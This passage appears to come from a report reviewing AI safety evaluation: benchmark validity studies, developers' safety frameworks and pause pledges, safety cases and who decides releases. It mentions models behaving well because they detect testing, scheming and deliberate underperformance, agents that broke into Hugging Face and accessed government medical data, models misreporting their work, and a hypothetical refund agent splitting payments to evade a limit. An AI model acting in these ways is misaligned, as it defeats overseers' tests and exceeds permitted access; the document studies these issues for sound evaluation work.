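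The review by Yu and colleagues fills that gap. They searched preprints and machine learning, language and fairness conferences for benchmarks related to safety, ethics, bias, privacy and similar topics. They stopped finding new patterns at around 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 170 (81%) tested only for known risks defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of attack prompts. Another 33 looked for new forms of a risk that researchers already expected. Five covered problems that are well understood elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers often overlook, and two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Testing for known risks is reasonable, but a developer can't conclude from passing those tests that a model is safe, because that claim also covers risks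 that nobody has listed.

Only 79 benchmarks (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a recognised social standard. The rest may still be sensible, but readers have no outside reference point for their scores. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls by half. Nobody has shown that users then encounter half as much harm, so a developer cannot use the fall to calculate how much safer its model is.

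Most of the benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Of the 36 that graded severity, only 14 gave a principled reason for their grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Some of the others relied on the designers' judgement or on labels from an AI model. Most benchmarks (68%) also tested isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer, although people who want to misuse a model can keep talking to it.

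Benchmark designers acknowledged some uncertainty in the results of 94% of the safety benchmarks, usually in a disclaimer. Together with the 16% in the broader review, this suggests that designers know their scores are uncertain but seldom measure by how much. A disclaimer is of little use to a release committee, which could do more with a range because it could check whether the whole range falls on the safe side of the threshold.

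Yu and colleagues say readers should treat their counts as indicative trends. Reading until no new patterns appear works well for discovering what kinds of problem exist, but is less reliable for estimating how common each one is.

A more important limitation of both reviews is that they cover published benchmarks, while developers seem to rely largely on private tests for their most consequential decisions. The reviews therefore do not show that the tests behind any particular release were invalid. Private tests may be better, because developers can build them from real conversations and update them often, or worse, because no outside reviewer sees them. Critics reply that a company that wants others to trust a score should supply the evidence for it.

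### Why the evidence is missing

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, four then working in industry and one in academia. They spoke to each by video for about an hour, then looked for common themes in the transcripts. They found the interviewees mainly through their own contacts and social media, and they acknowledge that the small sample and recruitment method limit the study. It is better evidence of how these problems arise than of how common they are.

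The interviewees hoped that people would use safety benchmarks to track progress, compare models across companies and hold developers to account. One suggested governments could use them to put regulations into practice. But the interviewees generally did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways. One had put his benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but could not tell whether any model developer had adopted it. Another thought companies sometimes publish safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign.

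This lack of feedback makes validation difficult. To show that a score predicts harm in real use, somebody has to compare scores with what happened after release. The people who build public benchmarks rarely have that information. The companies that run the models have user logs and misuse reports, but they seldom share those records or publish the internal tests they build from them.

Only one of the five interviewees regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They knew that benchmarks go out of date. People who post harmful material find new ways around the filters, and new topics appear, such as bad advice about weight-loss drugs like Ozempic. Developers may also train their models on published prompts, intentionally or not. The interviewee who updated his benchmark gave each dataset an estimated expiry date and believed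 that a prompt was valid only until he shared it. The others blamed a lack of incentives and the time and resources that updating takes. One had planned to improve his benchmark but lost motivation when he heard nothing about whether anyone used it.

The interviewees described validation as difficult but gave no figures for its cost. The mental health researcher said that meetings for clinicians to discuss their disagreements had been extremely hard to organise, and updating the benchmark would have required new data that was hard to obtain. Another interviewee said that validity was an extremely high bar, and that he was happy when people even tried to establish reliability.

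Some disagreements between raters may also be impossible to remove. One interviewee pointed out that people in different parts of the world do not recognise the same stereotypes, and thought that a benchmark should record the range of opinion instead of forcing a single answer. If she is right, training the raters more would make the scores look more reliable than they are. A release committee would need to know which groups considered an answer harmful and decide whose view counts.

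However, some of the problems that the two reviews found could be fixed at little expense. A margin of error takes little effort to calculate, and a clear definition takes a paragraph. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-chosen set of tasks can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run. Linking scores to outcomes is more expensive, and benchmark developers need help from AI companies to do it. Li and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect and pass on information about how companies use benchmarks. They also want companies to publish at least a high-level description of their internal safety tests.

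### Whether a flawed test is better than none

A developer with a finished model can't avoid making a decision, because withholding the model is also a decision. If the developer ignored every score that lacked validity evidence, it might have little left except its staff's impressions, which are also unvalidated. Waiting for full validation is not realistic, because researchers have been trying to improve the validity of human intelligence tests for more than a century, while AI developers sometimes release new models within weeks of each other. On this view, a test with known flaws is still more useful than no test.

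The critics accept much of this, but argue that a developer should keep the flawed test and claim less from its results. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes how this can work when there are no agreed correct answers to test against. If testers use the same scenarios and scoring rules each time, and report how much the results vary, they can still show that one model did better than another. They should also list what the scores do not establish, including complete coverage of hazards and fitness for deployment. A developer could then say that its new model refuses more of these prompts than the old one did, which is useful to know and much easier to defend than a claim that the model is safe. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They consider benchmark scores useful evidence that needs careful interpretation, and recommend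 against combining different kinds of evidence into a single safety score.

Sometimes it is possible to calculate how large a claim a test can support. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answers at all in a test. Suppose that the model's true rate of harmful answers is either *p* or half of *p*, and that the test has *n* independent prompts. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by:

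((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

The closer this number is to 1, the weaker the evidence from the test. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench, the formula gives about 0.07 if *p* is 1%, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 14 to 1. If *p* is 0.1%, it gives 0.77, and the same person should favour the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. If *p* is one in 100,000, the clean result gives them almost no reason to favour either rate.

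By the same formula, a developer would need 458 prompts to shift the odds by a factor of ten when *p* is 1%, but about 460,000 when *p* is one in 100,000. An ordinary benchmark can therefore support a claim that a model seldom insults its users, but even with a few thousand more prompts it could not support a claim that the model will almost never give working help with a weapon.

Kaur's calculation also shows why red-teaming can deserve more weight than a benchmark. If a red-team exercise would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, one failed exercise is as strong evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts when *p* is 0.1%. But if the exercise succeeds against safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety, however skilled the attackers are. These percentages are illustrative, and developers would have to measure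 the real ones, for example by trying the same attack on models they already know to be weak or strong.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which may not be true. If a model recognises that it is being tested and decides to behave well, its 520 refusals may all result from that one decision, in which case they provide much less evidence than the formula suggests. Kaur also sets two requirements besides sample size, and a very large test can fail both. The prompts must resemble real use, and good behaviour on them must carry over to prompts that the model has not seen.

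These points are a problem for developers who prefer to judge all the evidence together, because several weak tests do not necessarily add up to a strong case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example. Google DeepMind had prepared a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. The outside reviewers objected that the tests of stealth were less independent of one another than one might assume from their number, and that the safety case had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, they concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment.

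Salaudeen and colleagues suggest how to make a decision under these conditions. The developer first states how much risk it will accept, then marks where the evidence for its claim is weak. It demands stronger evidence, including independent replication, where the potential harm is greater. Developers, outside auditors and other affected parties review the claim together, and the developer publishes the decision with its reasons. The evidence may be sufficient, it may have specific gaps that the developer can manage with safeguards and a scheduled review, or it may be inadequate, in which case the developer has to collect more. The second outcome allows a release on imperfect evidence, so the critics' position is less strict than it first appears.

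It is less clear what a developer should do when the evidence is inadequate and collecting more would take months. The framework implies a delay, but these steps do not specify how long to wait or what to do if competitors carry on. Anthropic's argument about unilateral pauses applies here too.

Warnings may need less validation than reassurances. OpenAI based its Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra on a handful of targets. The rating would still have been acceptable under a rule that requires more evidence when a mistake could do more harm, because a mistaken warning would have done little harm. The same evidence would have been a poor reason to declare Astra harmless.

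A developer that wants to launch could abuse this flexibility to dismiss a bad result. It could nearly always find grounds, because almost no safety test has complete validity evidence. For example, it might cite a refusal test when three models in a row pass, then, when a fourth fails, object that nobody validated the test. That criticism would be accurate, but it would apply equally to the three passing results.

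## The case for decision rules stated in advance

If a developer says before testing begins which tests count and which results would stop the release, it gives up the freedom to dismiss an unwelcome result. People who favour rules stated in advance want developers to make this commitment publicly. They do not have to believe that the tests are perfect, because a developer that doubts a test can object beforehand, when it does not yet know whether the objection will help or hurt its launch.

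Suppose a company announces in March that it will not release its next model if the model misreports its own work in more than 1% of a secret set of coding tasks. In June the rate is 1.4%. Anyone who learns the score can predict a delay. The company may believe, perhaps correctly, that 1.4% is harmless, but to release the model it would have to announce an exception to its own rule. If it had announced nothing in March, it could have called 1.4% low, and nobody outside would know whether it would have said the same about 3%.

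A draft of xAI's safety framework contained specific capability thresholds. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI may have had good reasons for the change, and the draft did not commit it to keeping the thresholds. But outsiders could see the change only because xAI had put the thresholds in writing.

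Google DeepMind made a subtler change. Version 2.0 of its framework described a dangerous level of automated AI research as a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, from the rates of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", which makes it less clear what speed would trigger action. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this kind of change at either company. They acknowledge that a developer may have found its old wording poor, or tightened its internal practice while simplifying the public text. Outsiders cannot tell which unless the developer publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did at length when it dropped its commitment to pause.

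### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI measured how much developers commit to in advance. In the March 2026 version of their assessment, they compare twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They score each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider" because readers can hold a company only to the first.

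Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it followed the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
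| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

A typical company could nearly triple its score by adopting existing practices. The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from banks and power stations practices such as risk committees and internal audits. Some of the best practices come from companies with less capable models, which may find it easier to make commitments they do not expect to have to carry out.

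The second row matters most for a decision rule because it covers how much risk a company will accept and which measurements would show that it had exceeded that limit. Copying others would not help a company much in this area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet, in which case the low scores reflect an unsolved problem more than a lack of will.

Companies did much better on go/no-go protocols, which set out when a model may proceed, who decides and on what basis. These protocols were the strongest part of decision-making in the assessment. Nine of the twelve companies scored 50% or more, and six of those (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an Emirati technology company) scored 75%. xAI and Cohere scored 10%.

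Companies with clear protocols still score badly overall because a protocol can name the committee, the reports it reads and the executive who signs, yet define the passing standard only in words like "meaningful uplift". Outsiders can therefore often predict who will make a decision but not what they will decide. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and none scored more than 10% for measurable standards for safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

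The frameworks are also weak on what happens if safeguards fall short. No company scored more than 50% for a policy of halting development until it could meet its own standard. OpenAI commits to halting further development at its Critical level, but its policy does not cover withdrawing a model it has already released. xAI writes that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

Some companies have since weakened these pause commitments. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a red line. Some pledges now depend on what competitors do. One of the index's expert reviewers thought Anthropic's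 retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

This finding shows both a strength and a weakness of rules stated in advance. The reviewers could identify the retreat because the companies had published their pledges, which is how the system should work. But a company that can rewrite its rule shortly before the rule would bind it risks little more than embarrassment, and four large developers seem to have found that risk tolerable.

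Newer statements give outsiders even less to check. Anthropic and OpenAI both want it to be possible to slow down or halt work on the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind has said that he would back a halt. The Future of Life Institute objects that these proposals would take effect only if many companies in several countries stopped at the same time, on terms they could all verify. The proposals also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes.

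### The graders' own weights

Both assessments criticise developers for relying on discretion, but the graders use a good deal of it themselves. Stelling and colleagues give the four parts of their assessment equal weight. Within each part, they weight the criteria by how much they think each one matters.

These choices have large effects. The policy of halting development counts for 20% of a group of criteria that makes up 65% of the part on analysing risks. That part is a quarter of the total, so the policy counts for about 3.3% of the overall score. Anthropic received half marks for its policy, based on a version of its framework that still included the commitment to pause. If it lost those marks and nothing else changed, its overall score would fall by about 1.6 percentage points. Someone who thinks that a willingness to stop is the main purpose of a safety framework would want the fall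 to be much larger.

The marks also depend on judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. Two of them did the initial scoring and two others checked it. They marked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. But they publish the weights and a reason for each of the 780 marks, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the result.

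The ranking of companies' written commitments puts Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard that also counts other conduct, such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The two could both be right because they measure different things.

The Future of Life Institute relies on judgement more openly. It gave seven experts evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and let each expert decide how to weight the indicators within an area. It averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas equally, so a company's safety framework counts as much as its record on sharing information. The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. The index also gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 two letter grades, a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

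The two assessments agree that thresholds are rarely quantitative and that independent oversight is weak. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when examining safety frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

### Limits expressed as numbers

Some supporters of advance rules want numerical limits like those in older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

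Both limits state the highest acceptable probability of a harm. None of the twelve AI companies does this. OpenAI comes close by defining severe harm in numbers of deaths and dollars, but it does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Developers mostly use limits on a model's capabilities as a substitute for limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this leaves out much of what determines the risk, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and what other help they can get. Two models with the same score could pose quite different risks if one company sells only to hospitals it has checked and the other offers its model to anyone.

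A precise threshold can also be confirmed too late. One sign of Critical capability in OpenAI's framework is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is much clearer than "substantial acceleration". But OpenAI could confirm it only after operating above the threshold for months, so it would also need an earlier warning sign.

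Developers could allow for some of this uncertainty with a safety margin, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. If the concern begins when a model matches experts' score of 70%, a developer might act at 60%, in case its tests missed some of the model's ability or someone improves the model after release. Ziosi and colleagues write that developers often leave such margins out.

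Even a full set of numerical limits would not settle whether exceeding any one of them should block a release. Some industries let a company accept more of one risk if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues regard the choice as an open problem for AI, partly because cyberattacks, biological weapons and violations of people's rights have no common unit. To make its decisions predictable, a developer would have to announce both the limits and how it combines them.

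### Safety cases

Other supporters of advance rules would rather have developers commit to a safety case, a structured argument that uses test scores as evidence for particular claims instead of adding the scores together.

Imagine that a shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The details below are invented.

| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this shop's refund system, the agent will not pay a customer more than £100 for one order unless a person approves it. |
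| Argument | The agent could break the limit with one large payment or with several small ones, and it will do neither. |
| Evidence | The payment system blocked all 500 large payments that engineers attempted. In 1,000 test conversations with persistent customers, the agent split a large refund into smaller ones four times. |
| Assumptions | The agent has no other way to give customers money, and the test customers were as persistent as real ones. |

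A composite score would make this agent look excellent, because it passed 100% of one test and 99.6% of the other, for an average of 99.8%. But the safety case fails, because the agent sometimes does what the shop claimed it would not do, and a perfect record on large payments does not prevent the small ones. The shop could weaken its claim to "rarely" and decide whether that is acceptable. Or it could change the payment system so that the limit applies to the whole order, and then the claim would no longer depend on whether the agent tries to split refunds.

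The example mixes two kinds of argument common in AI safety cases. The block on large payments supports a control argument, that something outside the model prevents the harm even if the model attempts it. The agent's general tendency not to split refunds supports an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm. Developers can also make an inability argument, that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. Inability arguments tend to become harder to make as models improve, so a developer that relies on one should expect to need another kind later.

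Companies have begun to use safety cases for particular risks. Google DeepMind's framework relies on them, and OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It makes sense to cover training, because a case prepared only for release would come too late to address harm a model does earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

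A safety case works as a rule stated in advance only if the developer publishes its claims before testing, together with the results that would refute them. Otherwise, the developer could run its tests first and then write the most persuasive argument that the results allow. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed similarly required the company to specify in advance, for models that needed its stricter safeguards, what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk.

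Safety cases also depend on someone having thought of every important way things could go wrong. Engineers developed them for mature technologies, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that they are less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. For example, the refund agent might start emailing discount codes to angry customers. No payment would exceed £100 and every test result would still hold, but the shop would be giving money away because it had wrongly assumed that the agent could do so only through payments.

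### Who should make the decision

Someone has to judge whether a safety case is convincing or a threshold is strict enough, and at present that is usually the company that wants to sell the model. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson argues that no private company should have this power. Writing the day after news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, he thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision and deserved credit for it, but found it worrying that the decision was OpenAI's to make.

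Jackson's main reason is that companies profit from having the best model. The cancellation came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps acting responsibly, a competitor that is behind has a strong incentive to ignore safety concerns and catch up. Jackson also doubts OpenAI in particular, because it has repeatedly failed to contain its own agents and apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that some of them had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

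Aviation offers a precedent for having a regulator set the threshold, since the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But a regulator that took over release decisions would rely on the same unvalidated tests and would probably know less about the model than its developer. Governments also do not necessarily act on rules stated in advance. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. A developer would find it hard to plan around a standard that broad.

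A less drastic option is to keep the decision inside the company but take it away from the people responsible for the launch. Few companies have done this. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 0% for having a senior executive dedicated to risk. OpenAI scored 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by its board, which can reverse a decision. However, OpenAI's leadership may act without the advisory group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company remove.

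Who decides matters less when the rule is precise. If a company has promised not to release a model that misreports more than 1% of its work, almost anyone can apply the rule to a score of 1.4%. If the standard is "acceptable risk", the outcome depends heavily on who applies it. People who distrust the companies can therefore seek a more precise rule or a different judge, and progress on one reduces the need for the other.

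### Risks that the rule does not cover

The hardest problem for any advance rule is that it can account only for risks known when it is written, so it can pass a model that is dangerous in a way nobody anticipated. For example, OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra if it had treated its published thresholds as its whole decision rule.

Most frameworks do little to find such gaps. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other four scored no more than 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework, by contrast, set up a dedicated programme to identify new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

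A rule can also block the release of a safe model. Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that outscores virologists on a set of questions. Two years later its new model does so, but the company now has filters that reliably block dangerous requests, and it plans to offer the model only to hospitals. The rule would keep a useful tool from doctors for little safety benefit.

Developers have tried to avoid unnecessary stops by asking how much risk a model adds to what is already available. If a competitor sells an equally capable model with weaker protections, withholding yours may achieve little. But Ziosi and colleagues describe how the total risk can keep rising when every developer reasons this way, because each new model adds only slightly to the risk from the others and so looks acceptable.

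A better way to handle unforeseen dangers would be to stop the release if the model fails a stated test, but still let the company's leaders withhold a model that passes every test, even for a reason nobody had written down. Such a rule would have permitted OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Leaders could use their judgement to be more cautious, but not to release a model that had failed a test, where commercial pressure is most likely to distort their judgement.

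This does not help with safe models that fail. A company could reduce the damage by allowing changes to the rule but applying them only to the next model, and by publishing the old wording, the new wording and the reasons side by side. It would still have to hold back the current model, perhaps for months, while competitors sold theirs. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause partly because of that prospect, and other companies would probably want exceptions for the same reason.

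The one-way rule also gives up some of the predictability that made advance rules attractive. Outsiders could predict that a company would withhold a model that failed a stated test, but not that it would release one that passed, because the company might have found a new concern.

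## Do safety benchmarks measure what their names say?

A developer that promises to withhold any model that refuses fewer than 95% of harmful requests needs a test that measures refusal. If the test mostly measured reading comprehension, the developer would release models based on how well they read. The two large reviews of benchmark practice examined how researchers design and document their tests. Several newer studies instead run many models on many benchmarks and check whether the scores show the patterns that should appear if the benchmarks' names are accurate.

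### Comparing rankings

Psychologists usually check a new questionnaire against an established one, but safety researchers have hardly any validated benchmarks to use for this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) therefore compares all the benchmarks said to measure the same concept with one another. If the names are right, two refusal tests should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and a refusal test's ranking should be less similar to a reasoning test's (discriminant validity).

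The ranks below are invented, with 1 as the best.

| Model | Refusal test A | Refusal test B | Refusal test C | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Birch | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cedar | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Elm | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fir | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When no models tie, the formula is:

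ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The ranks on tests A and B differ by one place for four of the five models, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Test C is named as a refusal test, but it behaves like a second reasoning test, with a correlation of 0.9 with the reasoning test and −0.3 with each of the other refusal tests.

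Desai and colleagues did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which 17 tested capabilities and 39 tested safety. Benchmark designers describe similar aims in different words, so the researchers grouped these under shared labels. For example, they labeled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as "safety detection".

They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best model scored barely higher than the median model and four because scores depended too much on the format of the answer. One benchmark in the second group required one-word replies, although 52 of its 1,000 correct answers were two words long, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

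### Weak agreement between safety tests

Capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked the models in a similar order, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. For refusal, bias and safety detection, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A developer choosing between two bias tests could therefore find that they give unrelated rankings of the same models.

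The researchers also analyzed individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways, using one ability estimate per model for both benchmarks and using a separate estimate for each. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, separate estimates should barely improve the predictions. On a standard measure of predictive accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate estimates added 0.012 for pairs within the same capability concept and 0.032 for pairs within the same safety concept. The larger gain for safety is consistent with the rankings, but the difference is small.

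Among capability benchmarks, reasoning tests agreed with one another more strongly than safety tests did, but they agreed about as strongly with knowledge tests. Their agreement therefore does not show that they measure reasoning in particular, because a model that is good at most things will rank high on all of them.

Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, but the correlations differed in size by an average of only 0.04. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to score worse.

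Refusal and over-refusal tests worked much more as their designers intended. Over-refusal tests measure how often a model declines harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. If a model's refusal score rises, its developer should therefore check whether the model has become better at recognising harm or is just refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

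### When the format matters more than the subject

Scores on some bias benchmarks seem to depend more on how the benchmark works than on the kind of bias being scored. Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from different benchmarks should agree with one another. But the average correlation was 0.72 higher between a benchmark's own gender and race scores than between different benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias.

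In another analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. The effect was strongest for benchmarks in which an AI model marks free-text answers. But all of those were refusal benchmarks, and only one refusal benchmark used a different method, so the statistics can hardly separate the effect of method from the effect of concept. That one benchmark, a multiple-choice test, did group with the other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests.

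BBQ, a bias benchmark, is a clearer example of a misleading name. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The average correlations differed by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

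According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could report progress on bias after improving only the model's reasoning. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often.

When the researchers split the models by release date, eight of their nine main findings held for both the older and newer halves. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38, compared with 0.21 among the older ones). However, the researchers left out multi-turn tests, so their results don't cover most of what developers now worry about in agents.

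### Is "harmful refusal" one property?

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five benchmarks into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the leaderboard's refusal tests measure a single property, "harmful refusal", which is a model's tendency to decline requests that are dangerous or break its rules. Four of the five benchmarks could plausibly measure it. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to study. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67%.

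The researchers used the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. Of these, 199 ask directly for something harmful, 99 put the request in a longer scenario and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Their first test looked for patterns inside the table of passes and failures. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes a prompt is:

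P(pass) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's tendency to refuse, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates models with different tendencies. The function σ turns the result into a probability. If refusing harmful requests is one property, a single *θ* for each model should predict its answers about as well as several would. A model might still fail the scenarios more often than the direct requests, but only because the scenarios are harder.

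Stewart and colleagues fitted the equations to 80% of the results and predicted the rest. The best version with one tendency gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 72% (geometric mean). A version with separate tendencies for direct requests, scenarios and copyright gave them about 77%, and it did better in all five random splits of the data. Using HarmBench's seven subject areas instead of these three prompt types improved the predictions only slightly more.

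HarmBench's copyright prompts differed most from the others. A model that never memorised a book cannot reproduce it, so it can pass these prompts without refusing anything. Because they make up a quarter of the benchmark, a developer could raise a model's score noticeably by stopping it from reproducing protected text, without making it any less likely to help with a weapon.

When the researchers removed these prompts, separate tendencies for direct requests and scenarios still predicted slightly better than a single tendency in every split, with typical probabilities of about 76% and 75%. The two tendencies were also correlated at 0.79 in the main analysis. The strongest evidence against a single property therefore comes from prompts that arguably did not belong in a refusal test. For the remaining prompts, using one score loses some information, but probably not much.

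The other test used information that was not in the table: which company built each model. Two pupils equally good at mathematics should have the same chance of answering a given question correctly, whichever school they attend. Likewise, if only a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests determines whether it passes, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given prompt.

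Models with the same total score performed differently on 13 prompts, by a standard strict enough that chance alone would rarely produce even one such difference. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on direct requests, scenarios and copyright, only one prompt still showed a difference. One explanation is that two models can reach the same total by doing well on different types of prompt, which a single score hides.

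This is weaker evidence than the prediction test. It compares only 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic ones, and models from the same company are not independent because they share training methods. Matching within each type also uses the same prompts the researchers are checking, which could hide real differences between the companies. The test compares developers instead of using a second measure of refusal, so it could show that HarmBench mixes properties, but not that its scores agree with how often a model refuses elsewhere.

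Both tests also depend on how HELM Safety scores the answers. It uses two AI judges, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only when both gave it full marks. HarmBench's original scoring method might produce a different pattern.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), examined whether safety benchmarks measure much more than how capable a model is. Its title refers to the practice of presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. The study took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. It then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became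 its capabilities score.

Next, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, flipping safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They treated any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
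|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It does not repeat common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It does not favour stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get past its restrictions | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
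| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Tests of what a model knows about good behaviour seemed more likely to show this correlation than tests of how it tends to behave. Scores on ETHICS, for example, rose with capability, while scores for ethical conduct in a set of text adventure games fell. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because they found intuition a poor guide to it.

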